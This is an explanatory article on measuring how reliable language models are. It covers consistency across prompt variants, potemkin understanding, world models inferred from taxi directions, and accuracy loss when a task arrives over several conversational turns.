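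The exam's other headline figure is the Family Reliability Gap, which Kelly and colleagues calculate by subtracting family pass^4 from family pass@4. The gap ranged from 7.6 points for Astra to 80.1 points, and the top five models all scored 100% on family pass@4. Faisal describes family pass@4 as solving a family at least once. On that description, a model could fail the same variant on every attempt and still get full credit for the family by solving one of the other three. A score of 100% therefore wouldn't show that a model could do every task, and the gap could reflect inability as well as inconsistency.

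A family would produce about six wrong answers, close to the seven that Astra gave for each family it lost, if one prompt failed in all six rollouts or if all four prompts failed about a quarter of the time. Asking again would often help a user in the second case but not in the first. A tester can tell the two cases apart by looking at pass@4 and pass^4 for each prompt separately, which Kelly and colleagues also calculated.

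With 136 families of prompts, a score near 92% could also be off by as much as 4 or 5 points in either direction, so small differences in rank may not mean much. The researchers estimated this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole families at random and recalculating the score, which accounts for the grouping of the prompts.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Since 58% of the prompts include an image, the models' error rate on those prompts must have been at least about twice their error rate on text. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. This is consistent with a failure that happens before the reasoning starts, because a model that has misread which mug is steaming can still be wrong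 however long it reasons. Tools might help more, as they did when one model counted dots, but the exam didn't allow them.

The 73% figure also depends on which questions the researchers included. Constraint satisfaction, which covers instructions such as avoiding a certain word, has 13 families, while reasoning about causes has two. Those two families contain eight prompts, which is too few to show that models have no trouble reasoning about causes.

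### Easy for whom?

The exam's questions are meant to be easy for people, but human raters did not answer them perfectly. Faisal reports that at least three out of four raters got every seed in the final set right, and that raters averaged 90.8% accuracy on a single attempt. The best models scored 5 to 7 percentage points higher on single attempts.

There is no human score for family pass^4. People who are right 91% of the time might well make a mistake somewhere in 16 answers, particularly if they were bored, so the exam doesn't prove that the best models are less reliable than people at simple tasks. It does show that these models still make mistakes on questions most people can answer, often enough to matter if nobody checks the output. People's mistakes are probably more scattered, so a second person would catch many of them, but that would also need testing.

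The way the researchers chose the seeds also limits the conclusions. Between May and June 2026 they tried each candidate question four times on five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Google's Gemini 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that anyone could relate to it, and that a failure would look absurd. This left 321 seeds, and the exam uses 136 of them.

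Dropping questions that every model answers correctly is a reasonable way to build a benchmark, since such questions can't separate one model from another. But the resulting scores don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. Suppose only one in twenty everyday questions would have passed the filter, and a model never fails the other nineteen. A 2.2% error rate on the exam would then correspond to about 0.1% in everyday use. The true share is unknown, and the exam could also understate the everyday error rate, because real requests are often longer and vaguer than exam questions.

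Some seeds probably passed the filter by luck. Even if each of the five models had only a 1% chance of answering a question wrong on each attempt, there would be an 18% chance of at least one error in 20 answers. Such a question is not much of a weak point for any model. Only the seeds were filtered, so if their variants turned out noticeably easier, the difference would suggest how many seeds passed by luck.

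The filter may also have affected the ranking, because all five of its models came from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. A question that only a Claude model failed could enter the exam, but not one that only a model from outside these three companies would fail. Later models from the three companies may share their predecessors' weaknesses, which would put them at a disadvantage. The exam is more reliable for comparing a single model's results on different prompts, or its first attempt with its sixth.

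Rojas points out that small error rates add up when a model works alone through many steps, as they do when a user edits a picture repeatedly. The exam can't measure how quickly they add up, because every prompt is a single message and errors may be more or less common in long tasks. Conversations also make models unreliable in a separate way.

To learn how a model will do on real work, a tester should sample real questions without first checking whether a model fails them, then build families of variants around that sample. The lease test could use one question about each of 300 leases, each in two versions, with two rollouts per version. The extra answers would show whether a wrong notice date comes from a clause the model always misreads, the wording of the question, or chance in a single attempt, though they would not lower the upper limit on the failure rate.

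## Testing whether correct answers fit together

Variants of a lease question all test the same answer, but a tester can also ask different questions whose answers must be consistent with one another. If a model explains that a tenant must give notice in writing, but later accepts notice given by phone, at least one of those answers must be wrong.

A common test of this kind compares explaining a concept with using it. The tester first asks the model for a definition, then, in separate conversations, asks it to sort examples into correct and incorrect ones, produce its own example, and edit a faulty one. For the lease test, the tester could ask the model to explain what makes a notice valid, sort ten sample letters, write a valid letter, and repair one that gives too little notice.

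### Keystone questions

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) show GPT-4o failing such a test on rhyme. The model correctly explained the ABAB scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, though it seemed to recognise this when asked about the result. The researchers call such failures *potemkins*, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. They argue that no person would give this combination of answers.

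The argument starts from exams. An exam can test understanding with a tiny share of the possible questions about a subject because people misunderstand subjects in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

An *interpretation* of a concept is a function *f* that labels each relevant statement or example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A *keystone set* is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer without a mistake only if their interpretation is *f*\*. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers a whole keystone set correctly but its interpretation differs from *f*\* elsewhere.

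Suppose people hold only three views of the haiku: that it has 5-7-5 syllables, which is correct, that it has 5-8-5, or that any three short lines will do. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone, because only people with the correct view reject it. But a model that accepts 5-7-5 poems only when they contain no commas would also reject it. The model would pass the exam and still reject genuine haiku that contain commas, because someone writing an exam for people would not think to test for that error.

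We can therefore be sure that human exams are valid tests of a model's understanding only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. They may not, which is a threat to construct validity. Exam scores are still useful, because a model that scores 95% on one sample of questions should score about 95% on another sample of the same kind. But it may not be able to do the other things that a person with that score could do.

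### Errors on 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used definitions as the keystones. They judged 94.2% of the models' 224 definitions correct and counted errors on the other tasks only where the model had defined the concept correctly.

The classification examples included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts that psychologists had labelled for biases such as catastrophising. The production tasks added conditions, for example that an analogy about friendship use dialogue and include the word "gravity". In one editing task, the model had to complete a haiku with a missing section.

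The published classification scores are twice the error rates, so that guessing, which is wrong half the time, scores 1. The table below halves the scores to give the error rates. Its last column, also halved, comes from a separate test of self-contradiction, in which a model produced either an example of a concept or a deliberate non-example, then judged in a new query whether its output was an example.

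| Model | Errors in classifying | Errors in producing | Errors in editing | Contradicted its own output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |
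| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 11% (nine models) |

Each model had only one production task per concept, so chance could explain many of the differences in that column.

The researchers conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same concept, as well as wrong ones. The table shows stronger evidence of conflict for some models than for others. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted their own output about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 rarely did, yet they got about 40% or more of the production and editing tasks wrong, so self-contradiction is unlikely to explain most of those errors.

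A second automated test produced a different ranking. When a model correctly answered an MMLU benchmark question, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and then grade the answers in a separate query. For example, Claude correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered "third cousins", but did not endorse that answer when grading it.

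The grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time overall, ranging from 18% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude and GPT-4o, which contradicted themselves most in the first test, had two of the three lowest rates in this one. A figure for how often a model contradicts itself therefore means little without a description of the test.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on potemkins, because a model can also grade its own wrong answers as correct. But the test sometimes asked the model for a slightly wrong answer. If the model accidentally wrote a correct one and then graded it as correct, that counted as a contradiction, even though the model may have understood the concept.

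### Is using a concept simply harder?

A person who can state the rules of a Shakespearean sonnet may be unable to write 14 lines of iambic pentameter. Producing an example is often harder than giving a definition, so a higher error rate on examples doesn't by itself show a strange kind of misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they give no human error rates.

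The missing control is to give the same tasks to people who have defined the concepts correctly. If they got 5% of the classification questions wrong, the models' 27.5% would be strong evidence of a difference, but if they got 25% wrong, the questions would simply be hard. That is a real possibility for the Reddit posts, where the correct label was the majority view of three psychologists.

A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, disputes the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. Students memorise definitions and standard problems, and some pass exams without much understanding. A correct definition is therefore not a true keystone even for people, who can also fail to use concepts they can explain. This weakens the claim that models fail in inhuman ways, but a tester still can't treat a good definition as proof that the model will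 apply the concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tried stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions. However, the researchers credited a model with understanding a concept only if it answered all ten further questions correctly. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would meet that standard for only about 60% of concepts.

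### A similar test on 2026 models

The models in that study are now old. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the same idea to newer ones, using puzzles instead of literary or economic concepts. The puzzles come from ARC, a reasoning benchmark made of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

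For every puzzle, each model also had to write a program that carried out the rule, judge whether five new pairs followed it, create a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input. Software checked the answers, and every task began in a fresh conversation. The table gives the results for 400 public puzzles, each tested twice.

| Model | Usual ARC task | All five other tasks | Expected for all five if errors were independent |
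|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

Much of the drop from the first column to the second occurs because the second requires a model to pass all five tasks on the same puzzle. Gemini's success rates on the five tasks ranged from 76% to 88%, and multiplying them gives 40%. The models did better than this kind of multiplication predicts because they tended to pass every task on easy puzzles and fail several on hard ones. The change in ranking is more informative. Kimi was far behind Claude on the usual task but level with it on all five others.

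Beger and colleagues also looked at cases where a model had written a correct program. When the model's answer on another task was wrong, the program agreed with that answer only 21.1% of the time. A correct rule and a wrong answer will usually disagree, so this low figure is not very striking. Their published counts also show how often a model with a correct program got the other task wrong, which is more useful to know. GPT-5.4 misjudged 2.8% of the pairs it had to classify, Claude 6.6% and MiniMax 16.6%. When creating a new pair, models failed between 7% and 22% of the time.

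Those rates are well below the 27.5% and 40% for the older models, but the tasks differ too much for this comparison to show that models have improved. The newer models mostly ran with little reasoning effort, and had probably seen the public puzzles in training. On 50 new puzzles, they completed all five tasks only 1% to 8% of the time. No one tested people on the five tasks, and many people who understand a puzzle could not write a program for it.

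A model can also contradict itself between conversations because it worked out a different rule the second time. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but on only 146 in both. A tester can check for this by pasting the model's own correct definition into the later prompts. Any remaining errors would then come from applying the rule rather than finding it.

Five different tasks may also expose more failures than one task repeated five times. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had initially passed, five different tasks revealed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for a single repeated task. But this advantage depends heavily on one task, creating new pairs. Without that task, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%.

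### Questions about a model's own output

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) found a gap between models' ability to produce text and their ability to understand it. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summarising and common sense. In one experiment, the models first wrote answers and then chose the correct answer from a list. On ten of the 13 sets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing the correct one.

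Subtly wrong alternatives made the difference much larger. When choosing a summary of a news article, GPT-4 was right 100% of the time if the other options were plainly about something else, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. People remained accurate. The drop was smaller on a dialogue task. The researchers noticed that models made most mistakes when the options were long and difficult.

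In another experiment, models answered questions about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. People who read the models' texts answered these questions more accurately than the models did. West and colleagues assumed that people would do even better with their own writing, but did not test this.

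Writing and choosing differ in difficulty because a writer can give any of many good answers, while someone choosing has to deal with whatever alternatives the tester has found. Crowd workers judged the writing and often preferred GPT-4's answers for their length and elegance, so its advantage may partly reflect style. The image experiments don't show a model contradicting itself, because Midjourney made the pictures and other models answered the questions about them.

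A right answer can also conflict with the model's own working. Ananya describes an experiment in which Dziri's team checked each step as language models multiplied large numbers. Some final answers were right even though the steps before them were completely wrong, which Dziri attributes to memorisation. But in the problem about Alice's brother, correct answers usually came with correct reasoning. A tester who wants to rely on a model's explanations for a task has to check them on that task, even when the final answer is right.

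### Legal turns on an impossible map

Sometimes a model never states the rule it follows, so the tester has no definition to compare with its answers. The tester then has to check whether many answers could all come from a single *world model*, an internal representation of how some part of the world works, such as a map of its streets.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained only on driving directions had learned the map of Manhattan. They took pickup and drop-off points from taxi records and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a start and a destination, followed by directions such as north or east. Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some from random wandering.

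These models were small, with between 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They were trained for one task, using only directions, and could not hold a conversation or look at a map. Their failures show that a model can give good directions without a coherent map, but they do not show that a large general-purpose model lacks one.

The taxi models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. A simple classifier could identify the current intersection from a model's internal activity more than 90% of the time.

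The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by the model's directions. They generated 6,400 routes with the model trained on random wandering and used a program that added a false street only when no real one fitted. The resulting map included streets that were labelled northwest but ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers.

Occasional random errors might have produced a strange map even if the model had learned the real one. To check this, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just random.

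### Compression and distinction

Checking one turn at a time can miss this kind of failure. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

They therefore compare what a model allows after different routes. The idea comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that some sequence of moves can tell any two different states of such a system apart. A small map with five one-way streets shows how the comparisons work:

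```
C → D → E
↑   ↑
A → B
```

*Sequence compression* tests whether a model allows the same next directions after two routes to the same place. From A, the directions "north, east" and "east, north" both lead to D, where the only way to continue is east. If the model allows "north" after one route but not the other, it fails on this pair. The compression score is the average success rate over many pairs, where both routes in a pair have the same current position and destination.

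*Sequence distinction* tests whether a model distinguishes routes that end in different places. A driver who goes north from A reaches C, and one who goes north and then east reaches D. East is the only legal turn from either place, so the next turn alone can't show whether the model distinguishes them. But a driver can go "east, east" from C and not from D, so a model that allows "east, east" after both routes fails the test.

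The distinction score has two parts. *Recall* is the share of the real differences between two places that the model reproduces. *Precision* is the share of the differences the model implies that are real. In all these tests, a turn counts as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%.

### What happens after a detour

To see whether these failures matter, Vafa and colleagues added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

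| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest after random changes | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

Shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, around two thirds of trips would have no detours. The model trained on shortest routes completed 69% of its trips, so it apparently failed on nearly every trip that included a detour.

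That model was trained only on shortest routes. Nothing in its training encouraged it to give a legal but roundabout turn a probability above 1%, so its low distinction recall may partly reflect what it had learned to do. The model trained on random wandering is a fairer test of whether training produced a coherent map. It distinguished different places almost perfectly and handled detours well, but still failed the compression test for half the positions.

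A similar contrast appeared in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games and one trained on artificial games did about equally well on the usual measures, but the one trained on artificial games had much better compression and distinction scores. It also continued to play almost perfectly after forced moves, while the championship model failed immediately.

Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers for each set about which further clues could be true, and its compression score was only 0.21. The best of the eight models scored 0.53. These models are also old, but the result shows that the problem was not limited to small models trained on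 directions.

A tester can use both ideas on ordinary documents. If one amendment to a lease lengthens the notice period and another changes the landlord's address, the final terms are the same whichever amendment comes first, so the model's later answers should be the same too. To test distinction, the tester can use two leases with the same notice period but different fees for leaving early. The model's answers about notice should be the same for both leases, so only its later answers about the fees will show whether it has kept the leases apart.

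### Training changes that raised the scores

Two later projects changed the training and repeated the taxi tests. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. This encourages the model to keep a compact summary of where it is. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict up to eight turns ahead while keeping its internal predictions close to the states it would reach by following the real route.

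| Training routes and detour rate | Compression, standard training | Compression, changed training | Valid routes with detours, standard training | Valid routes with detours, changed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wandering, 75% detours (2025) | 0.65 | 0.71 | 85% | 95% |
| Shortest, 1% detours (2026) | 0.108 | 0.143 | 69.2% | 73.3% |

The 2026 gains are small, and both distinction scores got worse. Precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285, so a larger share of the differences the model drew between places were false. Recall fell slightly, from 0.210 to 0.201, which could be chance. Zhong and colleagues describe a trade-off in which training a model to look several turns ahead makes it treat routes with a shared future more alike, including some it should keep apart.

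Longer training may have helped at least as much as the new method did in 2025. Teoh and colleagues trained their model on the random routes six times over, compared with once for Vafa and colleagues. Even with standard training, the newer model scored 0.65 for compression, up from 0.50 in the original experiment, and completed 85% of trips with detours, up from 74%. Other differences between the experiments could explain some of this, but unfinished training probably caused part of the original weakness.

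The comparison also suggests that compression is a poor guide to how well a model handles detours. A model trained to predict several turns ahead matched the new method's 95% on trips with detours, but its compression score was only 0.64. Another method lowered compression to 0.32, half the standard model's score, yet its model completed 87% of trips, slightly more than the standard model. Testers who need to know how a model handles the unexpected should therefore test that directly.

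## Giving a task in several messages instead of one

Most tests give a model everything it needs in one message, but people often explain a task a little at a time. Someone might ask when they can leave a rented office, and mention three messages later that they signed a lease amendment last year. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which people who had to pass on complete instructions through a chat window included every detail only 34% of the time.

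To measure how much this matters, Laban and colleagues split questions from existing benchmarks into pieces called *shards* and revealed one shard per turn. A question presented this way is a *sharded task*. A tester can also give the model the original question, and so compare its scores on the same task in one message and in several.

### Splitting up a snowball problem

One of the GSM8K mathematics problems concerns Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour but loses 2 to melting every quarter of an hour. The solver has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The sharded version has five pieces:

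1. The question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight
2. The fact that he is preparing to fight his sister
3. His rate of 20 snowballs an hour
4. His target of 60
5. The melting of 2 snowballs every 15 minutes

A model that answers after the fourth piece will probably say three hours, which is correct given the first four pieces. The fifth piece changes the answer to five hours, so the model has to replace its earlier answer.

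The first shard states the overall goal. Each of the others adds one fact and has to make sense in any order. GPT-4o drafted the shards, and the researchers tested them joined into a single message, both in order and shuffled. They kept a question only if its score was at least 80% of the score on the original wording, then checked the shards by hand. Preparing 100 questions took about three hours.

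Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It could see all the shards, and each time it chose the one that best fitted the conversation and reworded it to sound natural. Nobody told the model under test that more information was coming. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out, so a model that answered after every message got several attempts, but only one in the single-message version. The researchers inspected 200 conversations and found that errors in the simulation had disadvantaged the model in about 2% of them.

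They used five conditions:

| Condition | What the model receives | What a good score helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | The original problem in one message | That the model cannot solve the problem |
| CONCAT | All the shards as a list in one message | That splitting the problem lost information or made the wording harder |
| SHARDED | One shard per message | That the model has trouble with piecemeal instructions |
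| RECAP | The SHARDED conversation, then a message repeating every shard | That the earlier conversation does lasting damage |
| SNOWBALL | One new shard per message, with all the earlier ones repeated | That the model needs more than regular reminders |

If a model does well with FULL and CONCAT but badly with SHARDED, the conversation is the likely cause.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ran each question ten times in each of the three main conditions and summarised the ten scores in three ways. The average is the ordinary mean. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile, which reflects the model's best runs. *Unreliability* is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between its good runs and its bad ones. Suppose a model summarises the same documents ten times and gets a score out of 100 each time:

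| | Ten scores, from lowest to highest | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95 | 90 | 95 | 10 |
| Several messages, first model | 60 every time | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Several messages, second model | 20, 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 90, 90 | 60 | 90 | 70 |

Both models lose 30 points on average. The first is now consistently mediocre, while the second still does almost as well as before in its good runs.

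These measures are cruder for tasks with right or wrong answers, where every run scores 0 or 100. A question that a model answers correctly in eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does one that it answers correctly in only two. Aptitude therefore measures little more than whether the model succeeds occasionally. Pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts are right, would distinguish the two questions.

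### 200,000 conversations

The main experiment tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used 600 instructions across six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling other software, solving school mathematics problems, describing tables, and summarising sets of documents. The experiment produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces. Scores averaged 39% lower than with FULL, equivalent to a drop from 90 to 55. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.4 to 68.1 on Python functions and from 97.8 to 36.3 on calling other software. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

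CONCAT scores averaged 95% of FULL scores, so the new wording explains little of the loss. The average is high partly because the screening removed questions on which rewording lowered scores sharply, but removing them makes the comparison between CONCAT and SHARDED easier to interpret.

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The contrast is partly due to how the two measures are defined. Four of the six tasks had right or wrong answers, and on those tasks a model that goes from ten successes in ten runs to five in ten loses no aptitude. But the result still shows that models could solve most of the questions in at least some conversations. Better models were also more reliable when they got the task in a single message, but all models were about equally unreliable on sharded tasks.

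In a smaller experiment, Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and sent each piece in its own message. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even with two messages. Translation was an exception. When each message added two more sentences of a German document, both models scored about as well as when they received the whole document at once. A translator can keep the translation of earlier sentences and add to it, whereas the fact about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

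### How models get lost

Laban and colleagues identify four likely causes. The best supported is that models answer too early. In the programming and mathematics conversations, the average score was 30.9 when a model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth.

Models also built on their wrong answers instead of starting again. Even their correct Python programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from a single message, possibly because they kept parts of earlier guesses. A third cause is that models neglected the middle of the conversation. After receiving eight batches of documents, they drew 20% of the citations in their summaries from the last batch and 8% from the second. The fourth is long replies, which went with lower scores on five of the six tasks. They have more room for assumptions that the model may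 later treat as facts from the user.

These are correlations. A confusing question could lead to an early guess, a long reply and a wrong answer, even if neither the guess nor the length caused the error. A tester could check whether early guesses cause wrong answers by telling the model, in half of the rollouts, to wait to answer until the user says the instructions are complete.

There is better evidence that something in the earlier conversation hurts performance. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 with CONCAT, 59.1 with SHARDED, 65.3 with SNOWBALL and 76.6 with RECAP. The last message in RECAP contains every shard, as CONCAT does, yet RECAP scored 14 points lower. The main difference is the preceding conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. This supports the paper's advice that users put all the requirements into one message and start a new conversation.

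Making the model less random reduced unreliability much less with SHARDED than with FULL. *Temperature* controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with FULL. With SHARDED, lowering it for both GPT-4o and the simulated user cut unreliability only from 41.0 to 29.7. Commercial models are not perfectly repeatable even at 0, and one different word in an early reply can change every message after it.

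### Unclear users or confused models?

The simulated user never says that an answer is wrong. It just supplies the next fact, which a model could take as a sign that the user is happy so far. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that this kind of misunderstanding causes the loss, and that the models are capable of the tasks. Training encourages models to give a helpful guess instead of asking a string of questions, so they guess what a typical user would want. The paper expresses the argument as a sum over everything the user might mean:

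P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The first term on the right is the model's ability to do a task once it knows what the user wants. The second is its ability to work out what the user wants. Liu and colleagues argue that conversation weakens the model's ability to work out what the user wants but barely changes its ability to do the task. On this view, a larger model would not help, because it would only get better at guessing what the average user means.

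Their experiment put a second language model, called a mediator, between the user and the model under test. The mediator rewrote the conversation as one complete request. It followed rules that another model had written by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions, using five examples per task. The table gives average scores on the four tasks whose answers are either right or wrong.

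| Model | FULL | SHARDED | SHARDED with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The FULL figure for GPT-5.2 is the mean of its four task scores. The published average is 92.7.)

The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss. Forgetting facts does not seem to be the main problem, because two remedies for forgetting barely helped. Summarising the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6 to 54.7, and a memory system that retrieved facts from earlier messages raised it to 56.5.

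This is good evidence that the models could do the tasks, but much weaker evidence that the user was unclear. The mediator is a language model that reads the same conversation, so by the last turn the conversation must have contained the necessary information. The paper's published example of the mediator's rules includes an instruction to ignore the model's replies, which would also remove the wrong guesses that Laban and colleagues blame. In the CONCAT condition, models already did well when the same fragments arrived together, with no replies in between.

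Two further controls could help to separate the explanations. In one, the tester would delete the model's replies from a sharded conversation and leave the user's messages unchanged. If performance recovered, that would suggest the replies had caused the drop. In the other, the tester would keep the replies but have the user say in each message that the task was still incomplete. If that restored performance, misunderstanding would be the better explanation.

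### Newer models and a split of the loss

GPT-5.2 lost 47% of its FULL score in that experiment, more than the much older GPT-4o-mini, which lost 38%. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found in a retest that the loss shrank from 39% to 33% in the newer models, and some lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

The 39% and 33% losses may not have the same baseline. The 39% loss is for SHARDED relative to FULL, but The Decoder describes the 33% loss as relative to CONCAT. The original loss relative to CONCAT was about 36%, so the improvement may be about three percentage points instead of six. The headline also presents 33% as a maximum, while the article compares it with the earlier average.

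Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, used CONCAT to divide the loss into a part caused by wording and a part caused by delivery over several turns:

FULL − SHARDED = (FULL − CONCAT) + (CONCAT − SHARDED)

They tested ten models on 750 questions that require combining several facts. The models answered both from memory and with seven kinds of software that search a document collection and pass the results to the model. Scores from 0 to 100 measured how closely the words of an answer matched those of the correct one. The table shows the points lost without search and with two of the search methods.

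| | Lost to wording | Lost to delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| BM25, which matches keywords | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| HippoRAG, which searches a network of linked facts | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

Without search, the average fell from 23 to 19, a relative loss of 17%. More than half of that loss came from the wording, which by contrast mattered little in Laban and colleagues' tasks.

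BM25 did badly when the question was reworded as a list of conversational clues, probably because phrases such as "that film" gave it little to match. Spreading the clues over several turns helped, since each turn was another chance to find the right passage. HippoRAG uses a language model to pick out names before it searches, which may be why rewording hardly affected it, but it lost more when the clues were spread over several turns. A tester who compared only FULL with SHARDED would see fairly similar totals for the two systems and miss that BM25's problem was the rewording and HippoRAG's was the conversation.

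Even when the search found every passage needed for both the FULL and SHARDED versions of a question, SHARDED scored 11.6 points lower. Across all the search methods, unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. A large loss is not inevitable, since one model, Gemma 4 31B, lost just 0.7 points on average, but its unreliability nearly doubled.

A conversation can make answers slightly worse even when the last message contains a complete request. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) placed such requests at the end of conversations on related topics and used a judge model to compare each answer with the same model's answer to the request alone. A score of 50% means that neither was better overall. GPT-5.2 scored 47.6% and GPT-5 Chat 40.2%. Training a small open model, Olmo 3 7B, on 10,000 additional conversations raised its score from 30.1% to 42.9%. Some of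 the weakness may therefore come from training mostly on single messages, which would be easier to fix than users' vagueness.

### Users who change their minds

In an ordinary sharded task, the user adds facts without changing earlier ones. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also had the simulated user revise the task. In Jay's problem, for example, the user might first give a target of 80 snowballs and later correct it to 60. The user might also add a condition and then withdraw it. The researchers used a withdrawn condition only if obeying it would change the grade.

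Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, each attempted 125 tasks. They got full marks on 58% to 64% of tasks when the final version came in one message, but on only 18% to 26% after the conversations with the most changes. Some of the errors in the conversations may not be the models' fault, since an audit could recover the intended final task from only 95% of them.

The changes also made the conversations longer, so Zhang and colleagues built a control with the same number of turns. The user gave the whole task in the first message and then repeatedly confirmed that nothing had changed. The average score in the control was 0.734 out of 1, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for the conversations with changes, so length alone explains little of the drop. But the control removed both the changes and the gradual delivery of the task, so it doesn't separate their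 effects.

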